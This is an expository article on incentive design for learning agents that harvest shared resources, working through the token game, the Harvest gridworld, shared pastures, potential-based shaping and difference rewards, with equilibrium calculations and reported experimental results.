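# Reward shaping and opponent shaping for cooperation in common-pool resource harvesting

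## The problem of shared harvests and the kinds of incentive

Economists call fisheries, groundwater basins, grazing land and irrigation canals common-pool resources because it is hard to keep people from using them and whatever one user takes is gone for the rest. When all users consider only their own harvest, they tend to deplete the resource, sometimes past recovery, even though everyone would earn more over the years by taking less. Computer programs that learn by trial and error to harvest a simulated resource have the same problem, and researchers have been testing remedies on them since the late 2010s.

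Most of these remedies change incentives. Reward shaping adds a term to the reward an agent learns from. In opponent shaping, agents influence one another through gifts, penalties or their own conduct. A central planner can also set prices or allocations. *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (Danassis, Erden and Faltings, 2021) lists as advantages of its method that it needs no new reward, no specially designed feature and no communication. This implies a criticism of the other methods, because an incentive has to fit its resource and somebody has to observe or report the facts it depends on.

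### Stock, flow and the cost that falls on others

In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Elinor Ostrom (2009) classifies goods by how much one person's use reduces what is left for others and by how hard it is to exclude people. Food and clothing are private goods because one person's use leaves less for others and they are easy to withhold. A theatre can also turn people away, but one spectator takes little from the next. National defence and weather forecasts are public goods because they are hard to withhold and are not used up. Common-pool resources are also hard to keep people out of, but they can easily be used up. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, add that a resource can be common-pool even if excluding people is possible, as long as it is difficult.

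A renewable resource has a stock, the amount present, and a flow, the new units that the stock yields in each period. The flow depends on the stock. In the fishery model that Danassis and colleagues use, if x units remain after the harvest, the next period opens with

x · e^(r(1 − x/S))

units, where r is the growth rate and S the level at which an unfished stock settles. Take r = 1 and S = 100. Harvesters who leave 50 units find about 82 the next time; they can take 32, leave 50 again, and go on like that indefinitely. If they leave only 10, they find about 25 and can take 15. If they leave none, nothing ever comes back.

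*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) follows standard economic theory in explaining why users would fish such a stock down to 10. Whoever takes a unit keeps all of it, while all users share the damage to future flow equally. One of eight equal users therefore bears roughly an eighth of the damage, and keeps taking as long as that eighth is smaller than the gain. Ignorance explains little of this behavior, because a user who understood the whole process still could not save the stock by holding back alone, and would suffer from the others' harvesting without getting a harvest in return.

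### The token game

Ostrom and the economists Roy Gardner and James Walker reduced this situation to a laboratory game simple enough to solve by hand. Eight players each divide a number of tokens between the commons and an outside option that pays a fixed return per token. The total return from the commons depends on how many tokens all eight put in, and the players share it in proportion to the tokens they each put there. Nothing carries over between rounds, so the game has no resource stock and isolates how harvesters reduce each other's returns within a single period.

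EconPort's *Investment Game*, a page in an online handbook of experimental economics, describes a game in which each player has 25 tokens. Each token invested outside the commons returns 5 cents, and X tokens invested in the commons return a total of 23X − 0.25X². EconPort attributes these coefficients to a later version of the game by Eva Ebenhöh, not to the original experiments, but they reproduce the two results that Ostrom reports for the originals.

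Write xᵢ for the tokens that player i puts in. Each of them earns 23 − 0.25X in the commons and gives up 5 outside, so the player's net return is

xᵢ · (18 − 0.25X).

One more token from player i brings in 18 − 0.25X, and it also lowers the return on every token already in the commons by 0.25. The player feels that second effect only on the xᵢ tokens that are their own. They stop adding when

18 − 0.25X − 0.25xᵢ = 0.

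If all eight players reason the same way, X = 8xᵢ and the condition becomes 18 = 2.25xᵢ, so each puts in 8 tokens. X is then 64, and the net return is 2 per token, or 128 for the group. This is the Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

A group that wanted the largest total would instead maximise 18X − 0.25X². Its condition is 18 − 0.5X = 0, because it takes into account the fall in return on every member's tokens. This gives X = 36, an average of 4.5 tokens per member, with a net return of 9 per token and 324 in total. The equilibrium yields about two fifths of that total.

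The optimum is unstable because each player can earn more by adding tokens. Suppose all eight players are at 4.5 tokens, earning 40.5 cents each, and one of them adds a token. That player gains about 7.6 cents and the other seven together lose about 7.9, so the extra token mostly transfers money from the others and lowers the group's total by only a quarter of a cent. If the other seven stay at 4.5, the player's best choice is a little over 20 tokens, which earns about 102 cents and reduces each of the others' earnings to about 23.

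Perolat and colleagues describe harvesting as typically the dominant choice in such problems, meaning the better one whatever the others do. The incentive to harvest is weaker in the token game, but the equilibrium is still wasteful. A player's best choice there is 36 tokens minus half of what the others put in, up to the limit of 25, so heavy use by the others is a reason to put in less, and the best choice is zero when they put in 72.

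Ostrom reports that laboratory subjects who played repeated rounds without talking did even worse than predicted, putting more than the expected 64 tokens into the commons. EconPort describes a cycle in which investment often began so high that returns were negative, fell to profitable levels, and rose again once the commons paid better than the outside return. The simplest rule that subjects gave in questionnaires was to put in more whenever a token earned more in the commons than outside, and less otherwise. Under that rule, investment settles only at X = 72, where a token earns 5 in either place and the net return is zero, which may explain part of the overshoot. Any learner that compares average returns will likewise invest past the equilibrium for players who work out what the next token adds.

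### Harvesting and contributing

Much of the evidence on shaping among artificial agents comes from public-goods problems rather than shared harvests. The experiments mainly use two simulated games, Harvest and Cleanup. In Harvest, agents pick apples that regrow faster where more apples remain. This is an appropriation problem, in which agents must limit how much they take. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a river, which makes it a public-goods problem, in which somebody must give up something to supply what everyone enjoys. Perolat and colleagues draw a related distinction within the study of the commons between appropriation, which concerns how users divide the flow, and provision, which concerns the supply of the stock.

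Both problems set private gain against the group's, and an incentive that works in one may work in the other. But in a shared harvest, others can take what one harvester spares, which matters for every method in this field. If one player in the token game cuts back from 8 tokens to 4.5 and stays there, and the other seven settle into their best replies, each of the seven rises to about 8.4. The total falls only from 64 to about 63.6, because the others take seven eighths of what the first player gave up. That player now earns about 9.5 instead of 16, and the others earn 17.8 each. In the usual public-goods experiment, where each contribution adds a constant amount to everybody's return, one person's contribution gives the others no such reason to offset it.

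Human behaviour also differs between the two kinds of game. Ostrom notes that subjects in simple repeated public-goods experiments began by contributing more than the equilibrium predicts and drifted down towards it, whereas subjects in common-pool games began with results worse than the equilibrium and slowly improved. Although agents in Cleanup collect apples, it is a public-goods game, so success there is weaker evidence about common-pool harvesting than it might seem.

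### Agents that learn

Researchers use Markov games to model harvesting with a resource stock and agents that learn. At each step, the world is in some state, such as the positions of all apples and agents. Each agent sees part of that state and picks an action. The agents' joint actions, together with chance, determine the next state and each agent's reward. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it sees, and it usually assigns a probability to each action.

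The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of its rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less:

Vᵢ = E[ rᵢ(0) + γ·rᵢ(1) + γ²·rᵢ(2) + … ]

Here rᵢ(t) is agent i's reward at step t, E is the average over random outcomes, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A reward 100 steps away keeps about 37 per cent of its value when γ is 0.99, and almost none when γ is 0.9.

A sole owner who discounts future rewards heavily can exhaust a resource. If a stock of 50 units yields one unit per step for as long as it is left intact, the endless yield is worth 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 this is 100, so the owner leaves the stock alone. With γ = 0.9 it is 10, so the owner harvests the whole stock. When eight agents with γ = 0.99 share the resource equally, the endless yield is worth 12.5 to each, but an agent that harvests first can take as much as 50. If all eight rush to harvest,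 each gets 6.25. Only this last case is a commons problem and calls for an incentive that takes account of other agents, whereas raising γ is enough to stop the impatient owner from exhausting the stock.

In independent learning, each agent improves its policy from its own observations and rewards and treats the other agents as part of the environment. It tries actions, estimates the return from each, and shifts towards those with higher returns. But the other agents are learning too, so an action that earned a high reward last week may earn a low one now. Most of the methods these agents use were designed for environments whose behaviour stays fixed. Danassis and colleagues make the task harder still by letting agents know only their own past actions and rewards, and not the stock or even how many others are fishing.

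### Reward from outside and from within

Extrinsic reward comes from outside the agent, such as apples from the environment, a gift from a neighbour or a fine from a planner. The agent's own program computes intrinsic reward, such as a deduction for earning more than the others. The agent learns from the sum of the two.

The source of an incentive makes no difference to learning. In the token game, a deduction of 2 per token has the same effect on a player whether its own program or a tax collector makes the deduction. The practical requirements differ, however. An intrinsic term requires access to the agent's program. In a mixed population it requires access to nearly all the programs, because an owner who builds restraint into one agent out of eight is in the same position as the player whose payoff fell from 16 to 9.5. A tax requires someone who can count the tokens and collect the tax,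 and a gift requires a giver who is willing to give up that amount.

"Opponent shaping" has a broad and a narrow meaning. Danassis and colleagues use it for any way of manipulating another agent, such as sharing rewards, punishing, or adapting one's own actions. The narrower meaning comes from research on LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), a method from 2018. In that research, the shaper treats the other agent as a learner and chooses its own actions or updates to influence what the other will learn next.

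A fisher who fines a neighbour for every fish above a quota is shaping in the broad sense, even without knowing how the neighbour learns. If the fisher instead responds to the neighbour's overfishing by overfishing for a week, accepting some loss so that the neighbour learns restraint by trial and error, that is shaping in the narrow sense as well. A single act can combine incentives with predictions about learning, as when an agent sets the size of a gift by predicting how it will change the recipient's policy. Below, "learning-aware shaping" means the narrow sense and "opponent shaping" the broad one.

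### Who changes what

The designs differ most usefully in who does the changing, because that decides what the party must know and control.

| Who acts | What that party changes | An example in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| The designer of the agents | The reward that an agent computes for itself | The program deducts part of what a player's tokens cost the other seven |
| A fellow harvester | Another agent's extrinsic reward, at the giver's or punisher's own expense | One player pays another for each token kept out of the commons |
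| A learning-aware agent | What another agent will learn, through the shaper's own conduct | A player puts in more tokens after a rival has done so, and fewer after the rival holds back |
| A planner who does not harvest | Prices, taxes or allowed quantities for everyone | An authority charges a fee per token, or caps each player at 4.5 |

The common signal used by Danassis and colleagues fits none of these rows. They left every reward unchanged and let the agents observe a repeating sequence of arbitrary numbers, which the agents could use like a calendar to take turns.

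## How self-interested learners harvest when no incentive is added

Perolat and colleagues built the Harvest game, which they called the commons game, to study agents that each learn only from their own harvest. The agents first picked the orchard bare. Later they brought the harvest back up by removing each other from the game, while those still in it kept picking freely.

### The game and the last apple

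Twelve agents move around a grid on which apples grow. At each step, an agent can move one square, turn, stand still or fire a beam. Each agent sees 20 squares ahead and 10 to each side, and earns a point for each apple it collects. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and then the grid returns to its initial state.

A picked apple can grow back in the same place, and the chance depends on how many other apples are within a radius of 2 squares. The chance per step is 0.1 with more than four apples nearby, 0.05 with three or four, and 0.01 with one or two. With none nearby it is zero, so a stripped patch stays bare until the episode ends.

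In a patch of five apples arranged in a plus sign, far from any others, all five squares lie within 2 squares of each other. The chance of regrowth on an empty square therefore depends on how many apples are left in the patch. Suppose harvesters always leave the same number of apples unpicked and pick each new one as soon as it appears.

| Apples left standing | Chance of regrowth per empty square | Expected new apples per step | Expected harvest in 1,000 steps |
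|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 51 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 102 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 33 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 44 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Leaving three apples is best. Leaving one does slightly better than leaving two, because each empty square has the same chance of regrowth and there is one more of them. Picking the last apple gains one point and ends a flow of 0.04 apples per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, that flow is worth about 4 apples to a sole harvester, who should leave the last apple. For one of twelve equal users, it is worth a third of an apple, which is less than the point gained by picking. Even if all twelve first let the patch recover to three apples, each user's share would be worth only about half an apple. Sparing the apple is also risky, since anyone else can take it on the next step.

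### The time-out beam and the four measures

The beam is five squares wide, and an agent that it hits leaves the game for 25 steps. Neither agent gains or loses points directly, but both lose picking time, the target while it is out of the game and the shooter while it chases and aims. In the human experiments that inspired the game, participants could instead pay a fee to lower someone else's score. Some later versions of Harvest return to fines. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022), the target of a hit loses 50 points and the shooter loses 1. A fine by itself lets the target keep picking, which matters for the recovery described below.

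No single score captures how well such a group is doing, so Perolat and colleagues defined four measures, which later work still uses. For N agents and an episode of T steps, let Rᵢ be the total reward of agent i and tᵢ the average step at which it collects apples. Each measure is an average over episodes.

- Efficiency is the group's reward per step: U = ΣRᵢ / T.
- Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality: E = 1 − ΣᵢΣⱼ|Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N·ΣRᵢ). It equals 1 when all agents earn the same. If one of twelve agents takes everything, it is 1/12.
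- Sustainability is the average time of collection: S = Σtᵢ / N. A steady harvest over 1,000 steps gives about 500, and a steady harvest that exhausts the orchard at step 200 gives about 100.
- Peace is the average number of agents in play: P = (NT − steps spent in time-out) / T. If each of the twelve agents is out ten times in an episode, the group loses 3,000 agent-steps and P falls from 12 to 9.

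Sustainability measures when agents collect apples, not how many, so a group that picks a handful at a steady pace scores as well as one that picks hundreds. The score therefore means little unless efficiency is reported with it.

### Plenty, collapse and recovery

The agents learned by deep Q-learning, each using a small neural network to estimate the return from every available action. At first they acted at random on every step. Later in training they acted at random on a tenth of steps and otherwise took the action with the highest estimate.

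A single agent on a small map came close to the best possible policy, although random movement sometimes strips that map of apples. An agent trained with this method can therefore learn restraint when it alone suffers from overharvesting. Perolat and colleagues designed the larger map for the main experiment so that one agent could not strip it alone but several together easily could.

For roughly the first 900 episodes, apples stayed plentiful. The agents wandered, picked what they came across, and soon stopped using the beam because it brought them nothing. Efficiency was close to its peak. But sustainability was already falling as the agents learned to head for the densest clusters, which regrow fastest.

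Then the harvest collapsed. The agents had become so good at picking that the patches no longer had time to recover, and every agent earned less as a result. At the worst point, the group collected less than half as many apples per episode as when it had moved at random, and the orchard was bare by about step 500.

The harvest began to recover around episode 1,500. When apples were scarce, agents learned that hitting a rival left more for themselves, and they gradually began hitting rivals when apples were less scarce too. Peace declined steadily while efficiency and sustainability rose, eventually to slightly above their levels before the collapse.

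Perolat and colleagues attribute the recovery to a smaller number of active harvesters. With some agents always in time-out, the rest can pick freely without depleting the orchard. The token game shows how this works even when the remaining players are as selfish as before. If four of the eight players drop out, the best choice for each of the other four rises from 8 tokens to 14.4, but the total in the commons falls from 64 to 57.6, and the group's net return rises from 128 to about 207.

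To test this explanation, Perolat and colleagues repeated the experiment with the beam disabled. Sustainability ended considerably lower, and the agents often exhausted the orchard before the episode ended. This is good evidence that the recovery depended on the beam, and that further training alone would not have taught the agents to hold back. The evidence for the three phases is less fully reported. A conference reviewer asked how many runs the main curves were based on, and the published paper does not give the number.

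### Guarded territories and unequal harvests

Restraint did appear where an agent could keep others out. In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could fire the beam. It learned to patrol a small area, drive the others off and keep a healthy stock of apples inside. It earned more than the other eleven, who shared most of the map and stripped it of apples. Like the single agent on the small map, it held back because it received nearly all the benefit of the apples it left unpicked. Perolat and colleagues compare this with lobster fisheries, where fishers have divided the grounds into territories.

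When every agent could fire, the layout of the map affected how much an agent gained by excluding others. Perolat and colleagues compared an open map with maps whose walls enclosed four regions. Where each region had a single entrance, one agent could hold a region, and harvests became much more unequal. Extra entrances, or no walls, removed most of the advantage of learning to guard first. If the regions were equally fertile, the early leader eventually lost its lead. If one region had denser apples, which regrow faster, the first agent to learn to hold it stayed ahead throughout training.

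### Tagging as a dominant choice

Whether an agent should tag depends on what the others do, and twelve agents have too many combinations of choices for an ordinary payoff table. A Schelling diagram reduces the problem to two options per agent. The horizontal axis shows how many other agents choose a given option, and two curves show what an agent earns from each option. If one curve is higher everywhere, that option is dominant.

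For example, suppose each player in the token game chooses either 4.5 tokens, the group's best level, or 8, the equilibrium level. If k of the other seven players choose 4.5, a player earns about 12.9 + 3.9k by choosing 4.5 and 16 + 7k by choosing 8. The second amount is larger for every k, so choosing 8 is dominant, although everyone would earn more if all eight players chose 4.5 than if they all chose 8.

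Perolat and colleagues drew such diagrams for policies that use the beam and policies that do not, estimating the payoffs by simulation. After 3,000 episodes of training, taggers earned more than non-taggers, however many of the other agents tagged. The Nash equilibrium of this two-option game is therefore for all twelve to tag. The average return over all agents peaked at seven non-taggers and five taggers, although a reviewer of the paper thought the curve looked higher at six. In either case, some tagging helps the group by reducing harvesting pressure on the orchard, but individual incentives lead to much more tagging than is best for the group.

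The diagrams also changed during training. After 500 episodes, when apples were still plentiful, each additional agent that gave up the beam lowered everyone's return. After 3,000 episodes, once more than five agents had given up the beam, each additional one raised the remaining taggers' returns and lowered the other non-taggers' returns. This is plausibly because the taggers had fewer rivals for territory, while more agents crowded into the unguarded part of the map.

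The diagram for restraint in picking is different. In *SocialJax*, a fast reimplementation of several such games, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed agents trained on the group's reward with agents trained on their own. On their open Harvest map, an agent did better with the restrained policy as long as all the others were restrained too. A single greedy agent severely cut the others' returns, typically by taking the last apple in a patch. Universal restraint is therefore an equilibrium when agents choose between these two policies, though a fragile one. The comparison leaves out intermediate policies, such as picking heavily but always sparing the last apple, and an agent might still gain by switching to one of those.

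### Judging an incentive against this baseline

Restraint and exclusion can both produce a larger total harvest, and efficiency does not distinguish between them. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) measures cooperation as the sum of all agents' rewards. By that measure, the third phase of Harvest would count as a return to cooperation, although the agents were fighting more than ever.

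Equality, like efficiency, can be high even when half the group is excluded at any moment. If the eight token players took turns sitting out, four at a time, each would average about 26 instead of 16, and their earnings would be equal. Only peace, or a count of active harvesters, would show the exclusion. Testing an incentive with the beam disabled is a more direct check, because any improvement must then come from how the agents harvest.

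Collapsed learners collected less than half of what random movement had brought in, so an incentive could double their harvest and still leave the group below its starting level. A fair test compares learners given the incentive with learners without it early in training, after the collapse and when fully trained, and trains both groups long enough for a recovery to appear.

### The three phases in later versions

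Recent reimplementations reproduce the collapse but not the recovery. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu (2026) trained ten independent deep Q-learners for 10,000 episodes in ten runs. With no added incentive, the average return per agent peaked near 67 early in training, then declined to roughly 50. Sustainability fell from about 480, close to the value for a steady harvest, to about 260. This decline is milder than the original collapse. Wu reports no later recovery in this baseline, even though the agents had a time-out beam and trained for several times as long as the original agents needed to start recovering.

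Guo and colleagues used a different learning method, proximal policy optimisation, which improves a policy in small steps. On the open map, agents that learned from their own rewards ended with a mean return of 67, against 420 for agents that learned from a common reward. On average, they left fewer than one apple on the map, compared with about 24 under the common reward. These results are from the end of training, so they show depletion but not whether the agents went through a period of plenty earlier.

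Differences in the rules may explain the missing recovery. In the version used by Guo and colleagues, an apple with one neighbour regrows with a chance of 0.001 per step, a tenth of the original rate, so a thinned patch takes far longer to refill when rivals are away. The beam can also remove players for less time. In meltingpot-pz's *Commons Harvest*, an adaptation of the game from the Melting Pot test suite, a player who is hit returns after 4 frames instead of 25 steps, so an agent would have to land about six times as many hits to keep its rivals out for as long.

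## Reward terms that keep the equilibrium and reward terms that move it

Agents that learn only from their own harvest tend to deplete the resource. The most direct remedy is to change the reward they learn from. Some added terms affect only how agents explore and leave every Nash equilibrium in place, so they cannot prevent depletion when over-harvesting is the only equilibrium. Other terms penalize an agent for the losses it causes, which moves the equilibrium towards the group's optimum.

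### Potential-based shaping

Designers first used shaping to speed up learning, and it sometimes backfired. Mannion, Devlin and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Credit Assignment in Stochastic Resource Management Games*, describe an agent that was learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. It also earned a reward for staying balanced, so it learned to ride in circles and keep collecting that reward.

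Potential-based shaping rules out such loops. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following term to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the agent's own discount factor. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted terms add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

because every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The total depends only on the starting state, which the agent cannot change. If the episode has an end, the end state needs a potential of zero, or the last term remains as an ordinary bonus.

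Suppose the potential of an apple patch is the number of apples standing in it, the discount factor γ is 0.99, and the patch holds four apples. If an agent strips the patch at once, the shaping term subtracts 4 from its reward immediately. If an agent leaves all four apples standing, the term subtracts 0.04 at every step, which also comes to a discounted total of 4. The shaping term therefore doesn't favor conservation. A plain bonus of 0.01 per step for each standing apple does, because it is worth a discounted total of 4 to the agent that keeps the patch and nothing to the agent that strips it.

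Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that adding a potential-based shaping reward never changes a single agent's best policy. Apart from rescaling, no other change to the reward guarantees this unless the designer knows more about the environment. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that this shaping has the same effect as using the potentials as the learner's initial estimates of future return. The choice of potential can therefore speed up or slow down learning by changing where the agent explores first.

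The result holds in a weaker form for several agents. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) compares one agent's returns with and without shaping while holding the other agents' policies fixed. Shaping lowers the return from every path by the same Φ(s₀), so each agent's best replies and the set of Nash equilibria stay the same. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) extends the proof to potentials that change during learning, provided that the shaping reward uses each state's potential at the time the agent reached it.

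When a game has several equilibria, however, shaping can affect which one the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a game where the first of two agents chooses between a safe state worth 9 and a risky one. In the risky state, the two earn 10 if their next actions match and lose 10 if they do not. Unshaped learners reached the best equilibrium 72 per cent of the time. A potential that favoured matching raised this to 100 per cent, and one that favoured mismatching lowered it to zero. Agents shaped to favour mismatching settled on the safe state, which is also an equilibrium, rather than on mismatching. Agents did settle on mismatching when they received a reward of 30 for it that was not potential-based.

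This assurance is a drawback for a shared harvest. The only equilibrium of the token game is 8 tokens each, and no potential can make 4.5 stable. Potentials can help where restraint is already one of several equilibria, as it may be in Harvest. Where restraint is not an equilibrium, the designer has to change what is best for each agent, which a potential cannot do.

### A weight on the others' earnings

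One way to move the equilibrium is to make agents care about one another's payoffs. Suppose each player in the token game adds w times the net return of every other player to its own. At w = 0 it is selfish, and at w = 1 it counts everyone equally. When it considers one more token, the player now also counts w times the 0.25 lost on each of the others' X − xᵢ tokens, so it stops adding when

18 − 0.25X − 0.25xᵢ − 0.25w(X − xᵢ) = 0.

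If all eight players have the same weight, X = 8xᵢ and the condition becomes 18 = (2.25 + 1.75w)xᵢ, or

xᵢ = 72 / (9 + 7w).

Each player puts in 8 tokens at w = 0, 5.76 at w = 0.5 and 4.5 at w = 1. The group's net return rises from 128 to about 299 and then to 324, so w = 0.5 achieves about 87% of the possible gain.

The social optimum is an equilibrium only when each player's reward puts full weight (w = 1) on the group's total. In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) define a game's selfishness level as the smallest share of the group's total that, added to every player's payoff, makes a social optimum a Nash equilibrium. They found that this level is infinite for the tragedy of the commons. A weight of w corresponds to a share of w/(1 − w), which grows without limit as w approaches 1.

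The required share is finite for a standard public-goods game. With eight players and contributions that double in value, their formula gives a share of 0.75, or a weight of 3/7. The giver loses 0.75 on each contributed unit and the other seven gain 1.75 between them, so a weight of 3/7 on their gain offsets the loss. In the commons, the group's total payoff is flat at its peak, so a tiny extra harvest there reduces the total by almost nothing but still benefits the harvester. Any weight short of 1 therefore leaves some temptation to harvest more. This matters little in practice, because a weight of about 0.97 is enough if players can put in only whole tokens.

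### Difference rewards

At full weight, every player learns from the same number, the group's total return G. A difference reward pays agent i what its own presence adds to that total:

Dᵢ = G − G₋ᵢ

Here G₋ᵢ is the counterfactual, the total the group would have earned without agent i. Since the agent's actions have no effect on G₋ᵢ, whatever raises Dᵢ raises G by the same amount. In the token game, the difference reward works out as

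Dᵢ = xᵢ(18 − 0.25X) − 0.25xᵢ(X − xᵢ).

The first part is the player's own net return, and the second is the loss its tokens cause the other seven players, which a planner could also collect as a tax. The player stops adding tokens when 18 − 0.5X = 0, which is also the condition for the group's optimum.

The two rewards have the same equilibria but differ as learning signals. Suppose the players choose at random and average 12.5 tokens each. One more token from any player then lowers G by about 32, so a player learning from G sees the effect of its own token mixed with equally large effects from the seven other players. Under the difference reward, one more token of its own still lowers its reward by about 32, but one more from another player changes it by only about 6.

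This clearer signal requires more knowledge. Calculating what would have happened without agent i requires knowing how the group's return depends on everyone's actions and observing enough of those actions. In the token game, the formula for the group's return and the total X are enough. With a living stock, the calculation would also have to include how the resource would have grown and how the other agents would have responded. Mannion and colleagues acknowledge that designers of complex systems may not know the exact formula, and point to early work on estimating the counterfactual instead.

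### Twenty herders on one pasture

Mannion and colleagues compared these rewards in the Tragic Commons Domain, a game in which 20 herders share a pasture with room for 80 animals. Each herder grazes zero to six animals. Every animal gains $1,000 in value if 80 or fewer are grazing. Each additional animal lowers every animal's gain by $15, down to $400 when all 120 are grazing. Herders choose how many animals to graze once per episode in one version and twelve times in the other, where each step is worth a twelfth as much. Overgrazing does no lasting damage, so this commons, like the token game, has no stock to deplete.

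If the other nineteen graze four animals each, a herder earns $4,000 by grazing four and $5,820 by grazing six, but the two extra animals cost the others $2,280 in total. Grazing six is the herder's best choice whatever the others do. If everyone grazes six, the herders earn $48,000 together instead of the $80,000 they would earn by grazing four each.

The herders were independent Q-learners that saw only how many of their own animals were grazing. They trained for 20,000 episodes in each of 50 runs, and the figures below are averages over the last 2,000 episodes. Herders rewarded with their own earnings made $51,617 in the one-step version and $49,282 in the twelve-step version, less than the roughly $60,000 made by choosing at random. Herders rewarded with the group's earnings made $79,367 and $78,657. Those trained with difference rewards made $78,821 and $79,207, and reached a high level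 sooner.

Mannion and colleagues also added four potentials to the herders' own reward and to the group reward:

- Fair gives a score for grazing four animals, the optimal number.
- Opportunistic scores a herder's animals at their full value as long as the pasture is below capacity.
- Greedy gives a score for grazing six.
- Counterfactual uses the group's earnings without the herder's latest change as the potential.

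They tested the first three in two forms. A potential on states scores the number of animals already grazing, and a potential on actions scores the herder's choice. With a potential on actions, the herder also adds the score to its estimates when it compares actions. The table gives the group's earnings in thousands of dollars.

| Potential | Own reward, 1 step | Own reward, 12 steps | Group reward, 1 step | Group reward, 12 steps |
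|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6 | 49.3 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Fair, on states | 52.5 | 49.2 | 79.4 | 78.6 |
| Fair, on actions | 79.6 | 79.3 | 79.6 | 79.2 |
| Opportunistic, on states | 71.4 | 76.9 | 77.5 | 76.2 |
| Opportunistic, on actions | 49.2 | 49.1 | 78.5 | 77.3 |
| Greedy, on states | 50.6 | 49.2 | 79.3 | 78.6 |
| Greedy, on actions | 49.2 | 48.8 | 65.7 | 71.9 |
| Counterfactual | 77.7 | 63.6 | 78.3 | 77.6 |

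As the theory predicts, Fair on states left self-interested herders close to where they were without it. Fair on actions, Opportunistic on states and Counterfactual all raised their earnings well above that level. Herders with Counterfactual still overgrazed, keeping about 86 animals on the pasture in the one-step version and 107 in the twelve-step version. The gains are surprising because six animals remains the best choice in the underlying game. The proofs cover the equilibria but do not guarantee that learners reach one. For potentials on actions, Devlin and Kudenko expected a similar result with several agents but did not prove it.

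In the one-step game, Fair on actions adds $4,000 to a herder's estimate for grazing four, more than twice the $1,820 it would gain by switching to six. In a fully trained learner, an equal deduction in the estimate should cancel this addition. The herders explored less as training went on, so they may have stopped changing before the advice lost its effect, or the cancellation may have been incomplete. In either case, the herders were following advice that went against their own interest, and the designer who gave it already knew the right number to graze.

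### A hundred herds on nine pastures

The second game of Mannion and colleagues, the Shepherd Problem Domain, has too many shepherds for any arrangement to avoid crowding. A hundred shepherds start on four of nine pastures in a three-by-three grid, and each either moves once to a neighbouring pasture or stays put. A pasture with x shepherds yields x·e^(−x/4), which is highest when x is four. The best arrangement puts four shepherds on each of eight pastures and the other 68 on the ninth, which then yields almost nothing. The total yield is 11.77, compared with 6.22 for an even spread.

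After 10,000 episodes, shepherds that learned from the yield of their own pasture reached 6.26, below the 6.95 reached by random movement. Those that learned from the group's total as a common reward reached 7.23, and those that learned from difference rewards reached 9.68, 82 per cent of the optimum. The advantage of difference rewards is much larger here than among the twenty herders, plausibly because each shepherd is one of a hundred contributors to the common reward. Difference rewards are also easy to calculate in this game. A shepherd affects only the pasture it is on, so the calculation needs only the yield formula and the number of herds on that pasture.

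Difference rewards still fell short. One likely reason is that crowded pastures provide very little signal. If seven pastures hold four herds each and the other two hold 36 each, moving one herd between the crowded pair raises the total by about 0.0002, whereas reducing one of them to four herds would add nearly 1.5.

The potentials in this game varied in how much of the best arrangement they encoded. Overcrowd One assigned each shepherd its own place in that arrangement, Middle sent everyone to the middle pasture, Spread assigned shepherds evenly across the pastures, and Overcrowd All favoured pastures that were already somewhat too full.

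| Potential | Own pasture's yield, on states | Own pasture's yield, on actions | Group reward, on states | Group reward, on actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overcrowd One | 6.23 | 11.74 | 10.25 | 11.73 |
| Middle | 6.26 | 0.45 | 10.50 | 0.47 |
| Spread | 6.23 | 6.32 | 8.31 | 6.43 |
| Overcrowd All | 4.91 | 6.72 | 6.22 | 5.06 |
| Counterfactual | 6.44 | – | 7.71 | – |

The effect of the Middle hint depended heavily on its form. Applied to states and combined with the group reward, it drew most shepherds to the middle, while enough of them discovered by chance that going elsewhere brought more reward, and the total reached 89 per cent of the optimum. Applied to actions, it pushed nearly all of them into the same pasture and almost wiped out the yield. Telling each agent what to do again produced the best results.

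### Shared reward and free riding

Full sharing rewards an agent for other agents' work. If one herder idles while the rest improve, its reward rises with theirs, and it may learn to idle. Its own work would raise the total further, but that effect is hard to detect in the shared reward. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, likewise warn that counting others' payoffs makes rewards noisier and can slow learning when an agent has little influence on those payoffs.

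Full sharing also does not determine who gets the harvest. At w = 1, every division of 36 tokens among the eight players is an equilibrium of the token game. Two players could put in 18 each and earn 162 apiece while the other six earn nothing from the commons, and all eight programs would receive the same reward. Difference rewards don't determine the division either. One way to address this is to add a separate penalty for unequal earnings.

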